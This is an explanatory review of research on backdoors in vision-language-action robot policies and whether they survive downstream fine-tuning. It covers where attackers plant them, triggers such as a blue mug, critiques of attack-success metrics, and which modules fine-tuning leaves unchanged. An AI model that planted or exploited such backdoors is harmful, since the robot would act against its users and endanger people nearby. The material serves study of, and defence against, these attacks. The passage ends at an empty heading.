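# Do backdoors in generalist robot policies survive downstream fine-tuning?

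## What does it mean for a backdoor to survive fine-tuning?

A generalist robot policy is a neural network that controls a robot across many tasks, and often across many kinds of robot, using camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. Research groups and companies train these policies on large collections of recorded demonstrations and publish the weights as a base policy. Other developers download the base policy and train it further on demonstrations from their own robot, which is called downstream fine-tuning. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has planted in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. If a downloaded policy has a backdoor, fine-tuning might erase it, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

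### From camera image to movement

Most generalist policies today are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from internet images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and continue its training on robot demonstrations. As *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes, the network receives an observation and an instruction, and training raises the probability it gives to the action recorded in the demonstration. On the robot, the policy runs in a loop in which the arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy uses that picture to compute the next movement.

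OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that Kim, Pertsch and colleagues described in *OpenVLA* (2024), has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts those lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language backbone, Llama 2, processes the converted patches together with the instruction and produces an action of seven numbers: three for the shift of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Since a language model can only output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, Kim and colleagues divided each number's range into 256 steps and reassigned the 256 least used tokens to represent them. OpenVLA works from a single image and receives no readings from the arm's joints.

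Other VLAs change this design's inputs, outputs or both. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) replaced OpenVLA's token output with an action head, a small network that outputs movements as continuous numbers. The modified model, OpenVLA-OFT, appears in several backdoor experiments. π0.5 takes images from several cameras, along with the robot's state (joint angles, gripper position and so on) written as text tokens. A separate, smaller set of weights, the action expert, then produces a chunk of upcoming movements at once. The policy in *SpatialVLA* (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a depth estimate to each image patch and still outputs movements as tokens, but it needs three per step where OpenVLA needs seven. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), backbones range from about 500 million to seven billion parameters, with most between two and four billion.

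### Why users train the policy again

Few people use a base policy without modifying it. Its training data covers certain arms, camera positions and ways of encoding movement, and a given laboratory or factory rarely has the same combination. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained OpenVLA only on recordings of single arms with at least one external camera. Qu and colleagues note that some robots have cameras on the wrist and others have them off to the side, and that arms differ in their joints, controllers and workspaces. They call fine-tuning on new data essential for complex tasks and new robot setups.

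If the training data already covers a robot arm, its owner can try the policy without fine-tuning, as Kim and colleagues did with two robots. For a different arm in a new setting, they fine-tuned the policy on 10 to 150 demonstrations of the target task. Full fine-tuning took 5 to 15 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Training the base policy took 14 days on 64 of them, so fine-tuning accounts for well under one per cent of the total computing. This is why people download a policy rather than train their own. The finished policy is therefore the product of a very long training run on 970,000 episodes that the user never saw, followed by a short run on a little of the user's data.

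### A robot and a mug

A robot arm in a canteen kitchen might work well all week, moving plates from a counter into a rack. Then someone leaves a blue mug beside the sink, and the arm starts dropping each plate short of the rack. When a cook puts the mug away, the arm works again. The mug is the trigger, and dropping the plates is the backdoor behavior.

The canteen case is a backdoor because somebody trained the network to respond to the mug in this way. Any policy can fail when it meets an object that was missing from its training data, and a badly placed mug may hide the plate from the camera, but neither failure is a backdoor. The owner could test the arm for months without the mug and find nothing wrong. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) staged much the same scene with a real arm, a blue mug and a bottle that the arm had to knock over.

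The canteen backdoor is untargeted, since it only makes the task fail. A targeted backdoor makes the robot do something specific that the attacker chose, such as putting the plates in the bin. This is much harder to achieve, because the arm has to carry out the wrong task over many steps while each movement changes the next camera image. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) studies targeted backdoors. A trigger also does not have to be an object. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task, which a casual observer might not notice in the camera images.

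### Where the backdoor gets in

An attacker can reach a robot policy at three points in its history, and the question of survival arises at only two of them.

One way to plant a backdoor is to alter the base checkpoint's weights directly before its release. The attacker could be the publisher or someone else who offers a tampered model for download. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attacker who uploads a tampered image classifier to an online repository and advertises it there. For VLAs, Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker has full control of the weights until the model is distributed and none afterwards.

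An attacker can plant a backdoor through the pretraining data without access to the weights. OpenVLA's pretraining data comes from Open X-Embodiment, a large community collection of more than 70 robot datasets. Kim and colleagues filtered it for a uniform format and a balanced mix of robots, tasks and scenes, but these filters would not catch a planted demonstration. OpenVLA also builds on Llama 2 and two vision encoders, whose developers released the weights but not the training data, so nobody downstream can inspect that data.

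The remaining point of entry is the user's own fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker poisons the demonstrations collected for it. In *BadVLA* (2025) the user hands the training to an outside service, which plants the backdoor along the way. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* again relies on poisoned demonstrations, so this line of work is still active. In such cases the backdoor goes in during the last training that the policy receives, and no later training exists for it to survive. Attack success rates above 90 per cent, which several of these papers report, show that the attack works on the day it is made. They are silent on whether it lasts. (The authors of *BadVLA* do claim that their backdoor also withstands further fine-tuning; Zhou and colleagues dispute it.)

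Broad surveys tend to put all of this in one class. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) classifies an attack by the boundary it crosses first, so anything planted in training counts as a model, data and supply-chain attack, even if a mug or a spoken phrase triggers it later. *SoK* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026) likewise places a backdoored checkpoint at the level of the foundation model, from where its effects reach the rest of the robot. This grouping is reasonable for mapping threats, but studying persistence requires separating tampering before the user's fine-tuning from tampering during it.

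### Three conditions

Zhou and colleagues give a definition that can serve for the whole subject. Write f(x; θ) for the action that a policy with weights θ produces on input x. Let θ₀ be the weights of an honest base policy, θ† the weights after the attacker's change, and θᵤ the weights after a user has fine-tuned θ† on clean data. A persistent backdoor then has to meet these conditions:

- On inputs x without the trigger, the tampered policy acts like the honest one: f(x; θ†) ≈ f(x; θ₀).
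- On inputs x′ with the trigger, it produces the attacker's action y\*: f(x′; θ†) = y\*.
- After the user's fine-tuning it still does so: f(x′; θᵤ) = y\*, although the attacker had no access to the user's data and no hand in the training.

The backdoored policy must also behave normally after fine-tuning, or the user will notice the problem and discard it. It should do the user's tasks about as well as a clean base policy given the same fine-tuning on the same data. θ₀ itself is no longer the right comparison, because the user fine-tuned the policy to make it act differently from the base.

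The equalities are too strict for real robots. When the trigger is in view, a backdoored arm misbehaves in some share of its runs, and that share may be smaller after fine-tuning, so persistence is a matter of degree. An untargeted backdoor also has no single action y\* to reproduce, because the attacker accepts any failure.

The phrase "after the user's fine-tuning" raises another difficulty, because the attacker must choose θ† without knowing the user's robot, the tasks, the number of demonstrations or which layers will be frozen. A backdoor may survive one fine-tuning run and disappear in another. Zhou and colleagues refer to survival under arbitrary fine-tuning, but a finite number of experiments can only establish survival under the kinds of fine-tuning tested.

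### Why the answer is not obvious

One might expect honest training to wash out a dishonest behaviour. The training objective gives no such assurance. In the usual form, which Guo and colleagues write out for VLAs, fine-tuning minimises

L(θ) = −E[log p(a | image, instruction, state; θ)],

where a is the action in the demonstration and the average E runs over the user's demonstrations and nothing else. Take two policies that act identically in every scene without a blue mug, and suppose that one of them drops plates when a mug is there. If no demonstration contains the mug, both policies have exactly the same loss. Clean data never marks the response to the trigger as wrong, and so it gives no direct correction.

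Fine-tuning can still change the triggered response by accident, because the same weights process scenes with and without the trigger. A small training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(θ). To a first approximation, the policy's output on a triggered input x′ then moves by −ηJ(x′)∇L(θ), where J(x′) records how strongly that output depends on each weight. This shift is zero only if the update moves the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the output on x′. We should expect some shift, because a counter with a mug on it looks much like the same counter without one, and both images pass through the same encoder and backbone. But no term in the loss steers the shift towards the correct action, so many thousands of steps might suppress the backdoor or barely affect it.

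People fine-tune base policies because some of what was learned in pretraining remains useful afterwards, which gives some reason to expect that a backdoor could survive too. Kim and colleagues compared OpenVLA, fine-tuned on a new arm, with a version that fine-tuned the underlying vision-language model directly on the same demonstrations, without robot pretraining. The version without robot pretraining did worse, particularly on varied tasks where the arm had to find the object named in the instruction. Something in the pretrained weights therefore remained useful even though fine-tuning updated all of them. This doesn't show that a backdoor would last, however, because the user's demonstrations constantly exercise skills like grasping and finding objects, but never a response to the mug.

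Clean data could correct a backdoor directly if it happened to contain the trigger. If the trigger is a blue mug, for example, the user may have one on the counter during some of the demonstrations. The person guiding the arm still racks plates as usual, so training on those recordings penalises the planted behaviour. Zhou and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the user's data contains no triggers. In a real kitchen, whether it happens would depend on how common the trigger is.

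Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg posed this problem in 2017, before VLAs existed, for a classifier of American traffic signs that an unsuspecting user downloads and retrains on Swedish ones. They assumed that the user retrains the later, fully connected layers and keeps the earlier image-processing layers unchanged. Someone who fine-tunes a VLA may update all of its weights, including the vision encoder's, and may also change the robot's body and action format. New experiments are therefore needed to tell whether an answer for traffic signs also holds for robots.

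Many of those experiments use two simulated test beds, LIBERO and SimplerEnv. LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *LIBERO* (2023), has three suites of ten tasks each that vary the layout (Spatial), the objects (Object) or the goal (Goal). It also has 100 mixed tasks, split into 90 short ones for pretraining (LIBERO-90) and ten long ones (LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10). This split is useful for testing whether a backdoor persists, because an experimenter can plant one during training on LIBERO-90 and then fine-tune the policy on another suite, as a user would. SimplerEnv reproduces common real robot setups in simulation, and its scores correlate strongly with performance on the real robots, according to *Chain of World* (2026).

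## How is survival measured, and what can the figures hide?

For image classifiers, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. A robot run has no such label, can last hundreds of steps, and can go wrong in many ways. Even a policy without a backdoor fails some of the time. Researchers therefore infer a backdoor's effect from task success rates, using several methods that can give very different numbers for the same runs.

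### The usual formula

*BadVLA* introduced a score that Zhou and colleagues took over for their own attack, which they call INFUSE. It needs four success rates. Write A₁ and A₀ for the success of the attacked policy with and without the trigger, and C₁ and C₀ for the success of a clean policy under the same two conditions. Then

ASR = min(1, (1 − A₁/C₁) × (A₀/C₀)).

The term 1 − A₁/C₁ is the share of the clean policy's triggered success that the attacked policy has lost. The factor A₀/C₀ is the share of normal ability that the attacked policy has kept, so an attack that damages the policy in ordinary use scores lower. The cap at 1 is there because an attacked policy sometimes beats the clean one by chance. In one of the *BadVLA* tests, the attacked policy succeeded in 96.7 per cent of untriggered runs and none of the triggered runs, while the clean policy succeeded in 95 per cent of untriggered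 runs. Without the cap, the attack's ASR would be 101.8 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues' result for INFUSE on LIBERO-Spatial shows the formula at its best. After clean fine-tuning, the attacked OpenVLA succeeded in 2.0 per cent of runs with the trigger and 95.6 per cent without it. The clean policy managed 96.2 and 96.9 per cent. So:

- 1 − 2.0/96.2 = 0.979
- 95.6/96.9 = 0.987
- 0.979 × 0.987 = 0.966, an ASR of 96.6 per cent.

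The policy nearly always completes its task until the trigger appears and then nearly always fails, so the effect is clear without a formula.

### General damage that looks like a backdoor

Low scores are harder to read. As a comparison, Zhou and colleagues also planted the backdoor only in the "sensitive" modules of OpenVLA, the parts that fine-tuning changes most. After fine-tuning, this policy succeeded on LIBERO-Object in 77.5 per cent of runs with the trigger and 76.0 per cent without it. The trigger does nothing, or at any rate nothing harmful. The clean policy's rates were 96.6 and 98.1 per cent, which gives:

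- 1 − 77.5/96.6 = 0.198
- 76.0/98.1 = 0.775
- 0.198 × 0.775 = 0.153, an ASR of 15.3 per cent.

The policy has become worse at the tasks in general. The formula compares its triggered runs with those of a healthy policy, so the score includes this general decline as if the trigger had caused it.

To see how large this artefact can get, suppose that the trigger affects neither policy and that the attacked policy keeps a fraction r of the clean policy's success. Then A₁/C₁ and A₀/C₀ both equal r, and the ASR is r(1 − r), which peaks at 25 per cent when r = ½. Leaving sampling noise aside, general damage alone cannot produce an ASR well above 25 per cent, but it may produce a lower one even when the backdoor is completely gone.

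Comparing the INFUSE result with four more rows from Zhou and colleagues' tables shows how poorly low scores reflect the trigger's effect. All the results are for OpenVLA after clean fine-tuning. Scores are in per cent, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Attack and test suite | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Gap | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE, Spatial | 95.6 | 2.0 | 93.6 | 96.6 |
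| BadNets-style, Goal | 91.5 | 78.5 | 13.0 | 17.1 |
| BadVLA attack, Goal | 75.5 | 67.8 | 7.7 | 22.9 |
| Sensitive modules, LIBERO-10 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 3.6 | 18.4 |
| Sensitive modules, Object | 76.0 | 77.5 | −1.5 | 15.3 |

The BadNets-style attack has a lower ASR than the BadVLA attack on the same suite, yet its trigger causes nearly twice as many additional failures. The BadVLA policy kept 79 per cent of the clean policy's success on untriggered runs, so an inert trigger would still have produced an ASR of about 17 per cent. Most of BadVLA's 22.9 per cent ASR is therefore probably due to general damage to the policy, not the trigger. An ASR like this does not show that a fifth of the backdoor survived.

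A simple remedy is to report the gap, A₀ − A₁, next to every ASR, along with the clean policy's gap, C₀ − C₁, because the trigger object can make a clean policy fail too. In one *BadVLA* test, a clean SpatialVLA policy picked up a drinks can in 80 per cent of runs without the trigger and 70 per cent with it.

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate a score by dividing the gap, A₀ − A₁, by A₀ and setting negative results to zero. The sensitive-modules policy on LIBERO-Object correctly scores 0. But the formula leaves out the clean policy's results, so the clean SpatialVLA policy with the drinks can would score 12.5 per cent despite having no backdoor.

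The choice of formula also matters for strong attacks. On a real robot arm, Fu and colleagues' clean policy completed a strawberry-sorting task in 26 of 30 runs. The backdoored policy completed it in 17 runs without the trigger and 1 with it. Their formula gives an ASR of 94 per cent. The *BadVLA* formula also counts the drop from 26 to 17 against the attack, so it gives about 63 per cent, assuming the trigger object does not affect the clean policy's success rate.

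Neither formula works once a policy can no longer do the task at all. Two comparison attacks in *BadVLA* left the policy with no successes under any condition, and both received an ASR of 0. Fu and colleagues had the same problem when testing a defence that prunes parts of the network. One pruned policy failed all 500 runs with the trigger and all 500 without it. Under the formula, this counts as removing the backdoor, even though the robot had become useless. They kept such runs out of their main comparison.

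Ratios can also hide the size of an effect. In Zhou and colleagues' SimplerEnv tests, INFUSE cut success at putting a spoon on a towel from 14.6 to 1.0 per cent, for an ASR of 82.1. It cut success at putting an eggplant in a basket from 96 per cent to zero, for an ASR of 96.0. The two scores are similar and count equally in the published average, although the attack caused about 14 additional failures per hundred runs on the spoon task and 96 on the eggplant task.

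### Failing the task and doing the attacker's task

Everything so far concerns untargeted backdoors, which succeed if the robot fails in any way. *TMT* (2026) runs three attacks on one LIBERO-10 task in which the arm should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. In one attack the arm wanders away from the objects, in another it neatly picks up and carries off the wrong object, and in the third it approaches the right object but opens its gripper too early. An untargeted score records all three as the same failed run.

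The natural measure for a targeted backdoor is the target success rate (TSR), the share of triggered runs in which the robot completes the attacker's chosen task. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores untargeted and targeted attacks differently. The untargeted score is one minus the task success rate, while the targeted score counts only runs in which the robot carries out the attacker's whole action sequence. In the paper's simulations, the BadVLA attack averages above 98 per cent on the untargeted score for every model tested, and the paper's own targeted attack averages 58.4 per cent on the targeted score. The targeted attack's goal is much harder to reach, so its lower score does not make it the weaker attack.

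The measures also have different baselines. A clean policy will rarely carry out an attacker's long task by accident, so a TSR of 20 per cent is already strong evidence of a backdoor. But clean policies often fail at their own tasks. Zhou and colleagues' clean policy succeeded in only about 29 per cent of its real-robot runs with the trigger object present, so it would score about 71 per cent by Li and colleagues' untargeted definition. Li and colleagues warn that failures may come from the model's own limits. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* addresses this by reporting a clean model's untargeted failure rate alongside those of the attacked models.

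If the robot cannot complete both the attacker's task and the user's in the same run, every run that counts towards the TSR is also a failed run, so the TSR cannot exceed the failure rate. The failure rate can still be high when the TSR is low. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* found that the triggers of earlier attacks often disrupt the original task without steering the robot to the attacker's target. Fine-tuning could reduce a targeted backdoor to the same effect. For example, a backdoor that made a canteen robot put plates in the bin might afterwards only make it drop them. The TSR would fall to zero even though the trigger still made every run fail. A persistence study of a targeted backdoor therefore needs both the TSR and the failure rate.

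Even two targeted scores may not be comparable. *TrapVLA* (2026) notes that Li and colleagues check for a specified sequence of actions, while its own evaluation checks whether the robot fails in a specified way, with separate criteria for each kind of failure.

### The score before fine-tuning

Measuring survival means comparing an attack's score before and after fine-tuning, because the later score alone does not show whether fine-tuning helped. Retention is the score after fine-tuning divided by the score before. Suppose a backdoor scores 40 per cent on a user's finished policy. If it scored 100 per cent in the base policy, retention is 40 per cent, and fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect. If it scored 40 per cent in the base policy, retention is 100 per cent, because the attack was already weak and fine-tuning did not weaken it further.

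Fu and colleagues check INFUSE in the right way, by measuring both triggered and untriggered success before and after clean fine-tuning. On LIBERO-Spatial, the attacked policy succeeded in none of 500 triggered runs before fine-tuning and none of 500 afterwards, while untriggered success rose from 96.6 to 97.6 per cent. By their score, the backdoor's retention is 100 per cent.

The score before fine-tuning is often not available in a useful form. *BadVLA* reports an experiment in which the policy learned one LIBERO suite, backdoor included, and then received further fine-tuning on the others. A policy attacked on the Goal suite had an ASR of 0.0 per cent on the Object suite before the further fine-tuning and 98.4 per cent after it. The backdoor was already present, but the ASR formula gave zero because the policy could not yet do any Object task. Retention cannot be calculated from that score,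 because it would mean dividing by zero. The same problem arises whenever a user adapts a policy to a robot it could not previously control. The best available starting score is then the one on the tasks where the attacker planted the backdoor (96.6 per cent here), with a note that the tasks differ.

Any fault in the score used to calculate retention also distorts retention. A backdoor whose ASR falls from 98 per cent to the artefact's 15.3 per cent appears to have kept about a sixth of its strength when it has kept none. Retention can also hide weakening when the robot fails every triggered run, because a backdoor can weaken considerably before any run succeeds. Zhou and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's hand under the trigger and found that user fine-tuning partly corrected the deviation caused by INFUSE but left a noticeable one. Measuring how far the triggered path strays from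 the untriggered one would reveal that change even when success rates are near zero.

### How many runs are enough?

Simulated runs take little effort to repeat. Fu and colleagues used 500 for each condition, 50 on each of ten tasks. With that many runs, a success rate of 88.6 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 85.5 to 91.1 per cent. Real-robot samples are smaller because someone has to reset the robot by hand after every attempt. Success rates on real arms also tend to be lower.

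Take a clean success rate of 29 per cent, close to that of Zhou and colleagues' real arm, and suppose that the trigger brings it down to 6 per cent. That corresponds to an ASR of roughly 80 per cent. Suppose also that the experimenter accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. The normal approximation gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

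n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.29 × 0.71 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.29 − 0.06)²

n = 7.84 × 0.262 / 0.0529 ≈ 39

About 40 runs with the trigger and 40 without are enough to show that a strong backdoor is still there. The *BadVLA* formula also uses the clean policy's rates with and without the trigger, which brings the total to 160 runs for one task.

Detecting a weakened backdoor takes far more runs. When Zhou and colleagues tested the BadVLA attack on covering an object with a towel, success was 24 per cent without the trigger and 18 per cent with it, which they report as an ASR of 25.0 per cent. Putting 0.24 and 0.18 into the same formula gives about 720 runs per condition. Few robotics laboratories would do that many for a single task. It is more practical to test on tasks that the clean policy does well, where a backdoor can cause a larger drop in success.

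A success rate of zero is also weaker evidence when it comes from a small sample. Using the same kind of interval as Fu and colleagues, zero successes in 500 runs puts the true rate below about 0.8 per cent, while zero in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per cent. The SpatialVLA success rates in *BadVLA* are all multiples of ten per cent, as ten runs per task would produce.

These calculations account only for chance variation between runs of a single fine-tuned policy. Fine-tuning the same base policy twice can also produce different results, because the order of the data or the random starting values of newly added layers may differ. Five hundred runs of one fine-tuned policy therefore measure that policy precisely but don't show whether a backdoor would survive another user's fine-tuning. Repeating the fine-tuning several times, with fewer runs of each resulting policy,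 would often tell us more about persistence.

### What a persistence result has to report

A reader who wants to know whether "the backdoor survived" applies to their own robot needs the success rates and run counts above, together with these details of the experiment:

- The number of fine-tuning steps. Li and colleagues saw their targeted score rise and then fall as training went on, even with the attacker's examples still in the data, and they suspect that the clean examples gradually won out.
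- The learning rate. *BadVLA* gives steps and learning rates for the attack's own two training stages but not for the later fine-tuning that is supposed to test survival.
- Which weights the user trained. A backdoor in frozen layers faces no direct change, so its survival there says little about a user who updates the whole network.
- The distance between the data used to plant the backdoor and the user's data. Moving from one LIBERO suite to another changes the tasks but keeps the same simulated arm, and a new arm with different cameras is a much larger step.
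- A clean base policy that has gone through the same fine-tuning, tested with the trigger object in view. Without it, nobody can tell a surviving backdoor from a mug that happens to be in the way.

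## Which parts of a robot policy does fine-tuning change?

A developer who downloads a base policy has to decide which of its weights to train. Many accept the default settings of the software that comes with the model. Some defaults update every weight, while others leave most of the network unchanged. If a backdoor sits in weights that the developer never trains, fine-tuning on clean data cannot alter it directly.

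### Recipes and their defaults

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues adapted OpenVLA to a new arm this way. Full fine-tuning is also the default for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in the openpi code from the company Physical Intelligence. Test code in a copy of openpi uploaded by Sichang0621 checks that the default configuration freezes nothing. Hugging Face's robotics library, LeRobot, has its own version of π0.5. The training command in Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) Policy* sets no freezing options, so it also trains the whole model.

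The main obstacle to full fine-tuning is memory. Physical Intelligence estimates that it needs more than 70 GB on a single graphics processor, against a little over 22.5 GB for LoRA. LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. The user picks the rank r and the scaling factor α. At r = 64, A and B together hold about 524,000 trainable numbers, roughly 3 per cent of the 16.8 million numbers in W.

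Which parts of a policy stay fixed during LoRA fine-tuning depends on the implementation. When openpi applies LoRA to the language model, it freezes only the original language-model weights and still trains the vision encoder and action expert in full. For SmolVLA, a small policy of about 450 million parameters, LeRobot by default applies LoRA only to some attention layers in the action expert and to the layers that handle robot states and actions, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning with 🤗 PEFT*. The backbone does not change.

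Ordinary fine-tuning of SmolVLA also leaves the backbone unchanged. *Add SmolVLA (#1175)*, the code change that added the model to LeRobot, freezes the vision encoder and trains only the action expert and the layer for the robot's state. Mehul2112 reports a run of this kind in *smolvla black cube expert*. It trained about 100 million parameters, so more than three quarters of the policy kept its downloaded weights.

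GR00T, NVIDIA's family of policies for humanoid robots, has a similar default. According to NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.6 Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning trains the action head and the adapter layers leading into it by default, and users with enough memory can also train the language or vision parts. A user's guide, *gr00t ffw sg2 finetune*, describes the same default for the newer N1.7.

Moving a policy to a different robot can require training certain layers. LimX Dynamics' *π₀.₅ Model Training* includes settings for moving π0 from LIBERO's single arm to the two-armed Aloha robot. The state input grows from 8 numbers to 14 and each action from 7 to 14, so the old input and output layers no longer fit. LimX Dynamics trains these layers and the action expert but freezes the backbone, reasoning that the backbone has already had enough pretraining.

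| Policy and recipe | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, full fine-tuning | All weights | Nothing |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Backbone, new action head, state projector | No whole part |
| π0 in openpi, default | All weights | Nothing |
| π0 in openpi, language-model LoRA | LoRA matrices, vision encoder, action expert | Original language-model weights |
| π0.5 in LeRobot, default | All weights | Nothing |
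| SmolVLA, default | Action expert, state layer | Vision encoder, language backbone |
| SmolVLA, default LoRA | LoRA matrices in the action expert, state and action layers | Backbone, original expert weights |
| GR00T N1.6 and N1.7, default | Action head, adapter layers | Vision and language backbone |

Users can override all of these settings. The *Pi 0.5* model card, for example, describes a π0.5 checkpoint in which only the action expert was fine-tuned. To know which parts of a given policy changed, one needs the settings of the fine-tuning run as well as the model's name.

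### What a frozen part keeps

A backdoor planted in frozen weights is still there after fine-tuning, but whether it still affects the robot depends on the parts around them.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains that the action expert in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 receives information from the camera image only through the backbone's output. Suppose an attacker has altered the backbone so that a blue mug produces a very unusual output, and a user then freezes the backbone and trains the action expert on clean demonstrations. The mug will still produce the unusual output. The action expert received nothing like it during the user's training, so the arm may well do something wrong. Any wrong movement is enough for an untargeted backdoor, but a targeted backdoor needs a particular movement, which the retrained expert may no longer produce in response to the unusual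 output.

A backdoor in the action expert is more exposed to fine-tuning, because SmolVLA and GR00T by default train only that part of the model or parts near it. Frozen layers may also receive different inputs if earlier layers change. This happens with openpi's language-model LoRA, where the vision encoder is still being trained and its outputs go to a language model whose weights are mostly fixed.

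### Knowledge insulation

Training an action expert can damage the backbone it is attached to. The training procedure measures the error in the predicted movement and works backwards through the network to compute gradients, which specify how each weight should change. A newly added expert has random weights, so the gradients it passes back to the backbone are of little use at first. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) found that such gradients made policies worse at following instructions. In one example, π0 was supposed to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

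Their remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks gradients from the action expert to the backbone. It uses a stop-gradient operator, sg, which leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass, sg(x) = x, but is treated as a constant when gradients are computed. The expert still receives the backbone's output. *FineART* (2026) shows for its own model that this makes the gradient of the action loss with respect to the backbone's weights exactly zero without changing the forward computation.

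This does not freeze the backbone. Driess and colleagues also train it to predict movements as discrete tokens, so the total loss has two terms:

L = L_tokens + L_expert, and ∇L = ∇L_tokens for the backbone's weights.

In one test, freezing the backbone led to a reported performance of 0 per cent, but that backbone came from an ordinary vision-language model and had not been trained on robot data. The situation is different for SmolVLA and GR00T users who freeze the backbone, because the action part they download has already been trained on robot data.

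Insulation therefore removes one source of change to a backdoor but leaves another. *LabVLA* (2026), a policy for laboratory work, uses insulation in a later training stage and keeps the token losses active so that the backbone can keep learning. By default, OpenTau, a third-party toolkit, both insulates the backbone of its pi07 policy and freezes the vision encoder, so a backdoor in the encoder would keep its weights, while one in the language layers might not.

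### Measuring how far each part moves

Even when every weight is trainable, fine-tuning changes some parts of a robot policy much more than others. Zhou and colleagues used three measures to compare each module of OpenVLA-OFT before and after clean fine-tuning on four LIBERO suites and on recordings from a real robot.

The mean absolute parameter difference is the average distance that the weights in module i moved:

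Dᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σₚ |θₚ(after) − θₚ(before)|,

where Nᵢ is the number of weights in the module.

The Fisher-normalised difference gives more importance to weights that strongly affect the loss ℓ. The Fisher value of a weight is the average of its squared gradient over a sample of data, Fₚ = E[(∂ℓ/∂θₚ)²], and the measure is

Fᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σₚ |θₚ(after) − θₚ(before)| √Fₚ.

The activation shift ignores the weights and compares what the module outputs for the same inputs before and after:

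Aᵢ = 1 − CKA(Hᵢ(before), Hᵢ(after)).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two sets of outputs have the same geometry, meaning that inputs with similar outputs in one set also have similar outputs in the other. In its common linear form, for output matrices X and Y with their column means subtracted, CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the geometry is the same, so the shift is zero.

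Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuning changed the parameters of the vision backbone, the language backbone and the projector between them 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head and the state projector. They conclude that a backdoor will last in the parts that change least. Backdoors they planted in those parts did outlast those planted elsewhere, but the size of the parameter changes alone would not justify the conclusion.

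### Why small drift is weak evidence

A ratio of 1,000 to 1 can mean that the backbone hardly changed or that the head changed a great deal. OpenVLA has no separate action head and no input for joint readings, so both parts start from random weights when a developer adds them and have to change a lot before the robot can do anything useful. The ratio also depends on the fine-tuning method, and Zhou and colleagues do not specify in their paper's main text whether the user's fine-tuning was full or used LoRA. With LoRA, the backbone can change only through the small added matrices, while a new head would normally train in full.

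The first two measures are also averages, so they don't reflect how many weights a module has. Suppose that seven billion backbone weights each move by 0.00001, and 100 million weights in the head each move by 0.001. The head's average movement is 100 times larger than the backbone's, but its total movement is only about 1.4 times larger (100,000 versus 70,000).

How much the policy's behaviour changes depends on whether the small weight changes reinforce or cancel each other. For example, a single unit in the backbone might have 4,000 inputs, each either +1 or −1, which it multiplies by weights of typical size 0.02 and adds up. If the signs of the inputs and weights are unrelated, the unit's output will typically be around √4,000 × 0.02 = 1.26. Fine-tuning might then change every weight by 0.0001, or 0.5% of its typical size.

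- If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the inputs, the output typically shifts by √4,000 × 0.0001 = 0.006, or 0.5 per cent of its usual size.
- If each change has the same sign as its input, the output shifts by 4,000 × 0.0001 = 0.4, or almost a third of its usual size.

The mean absolute difference is 0.0001 in both cases. Training tends to produce changes that reinforce each other, because the gradient for a unit like this is proportional to its inputs. A tiny average change in the weights can therefore produce a large change in what the backbone computes.

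A backdoor depends on the difference between the unit's output with and without the trigger, and in this example fine-tuning leaves that difference mostly intact. Suppose that putting the trigger, a mug, in the picture flips 400 of the 4,000 inputs. The reinforcing changes then shift the output by (3,600 − 400) × 0.0001 = 0.32, compared with 0.4 without the mug, so the difference changes by only 0.08. Even with no backdoor, flipping 400 inputs would typically change this unit's output by 2 × √400 × 0.02 = 0.8, and a planted response could be much larger. In a real policy, the shift passes through dozens of further layers that may amplify or suppress it, so this arithmetic can't show whether a backdoor would survive.

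A more basic problem with using these measures to predict survival is that Zhou and colleagues applied them to clean fine-tuning. Neither the Fisher value nor the activation shift reveals much about triggered inputs unless the sample includes some. A weight that matters only when the mug is in view has a Fisher value near zero on mug-free data, so even a large change to it would barely register. But if a weight has almost no effect on the loss without the mug, clean training is unlikely to move it much, which is a better argument for survival than the drift figures.

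### How much do pretrained policies forget?

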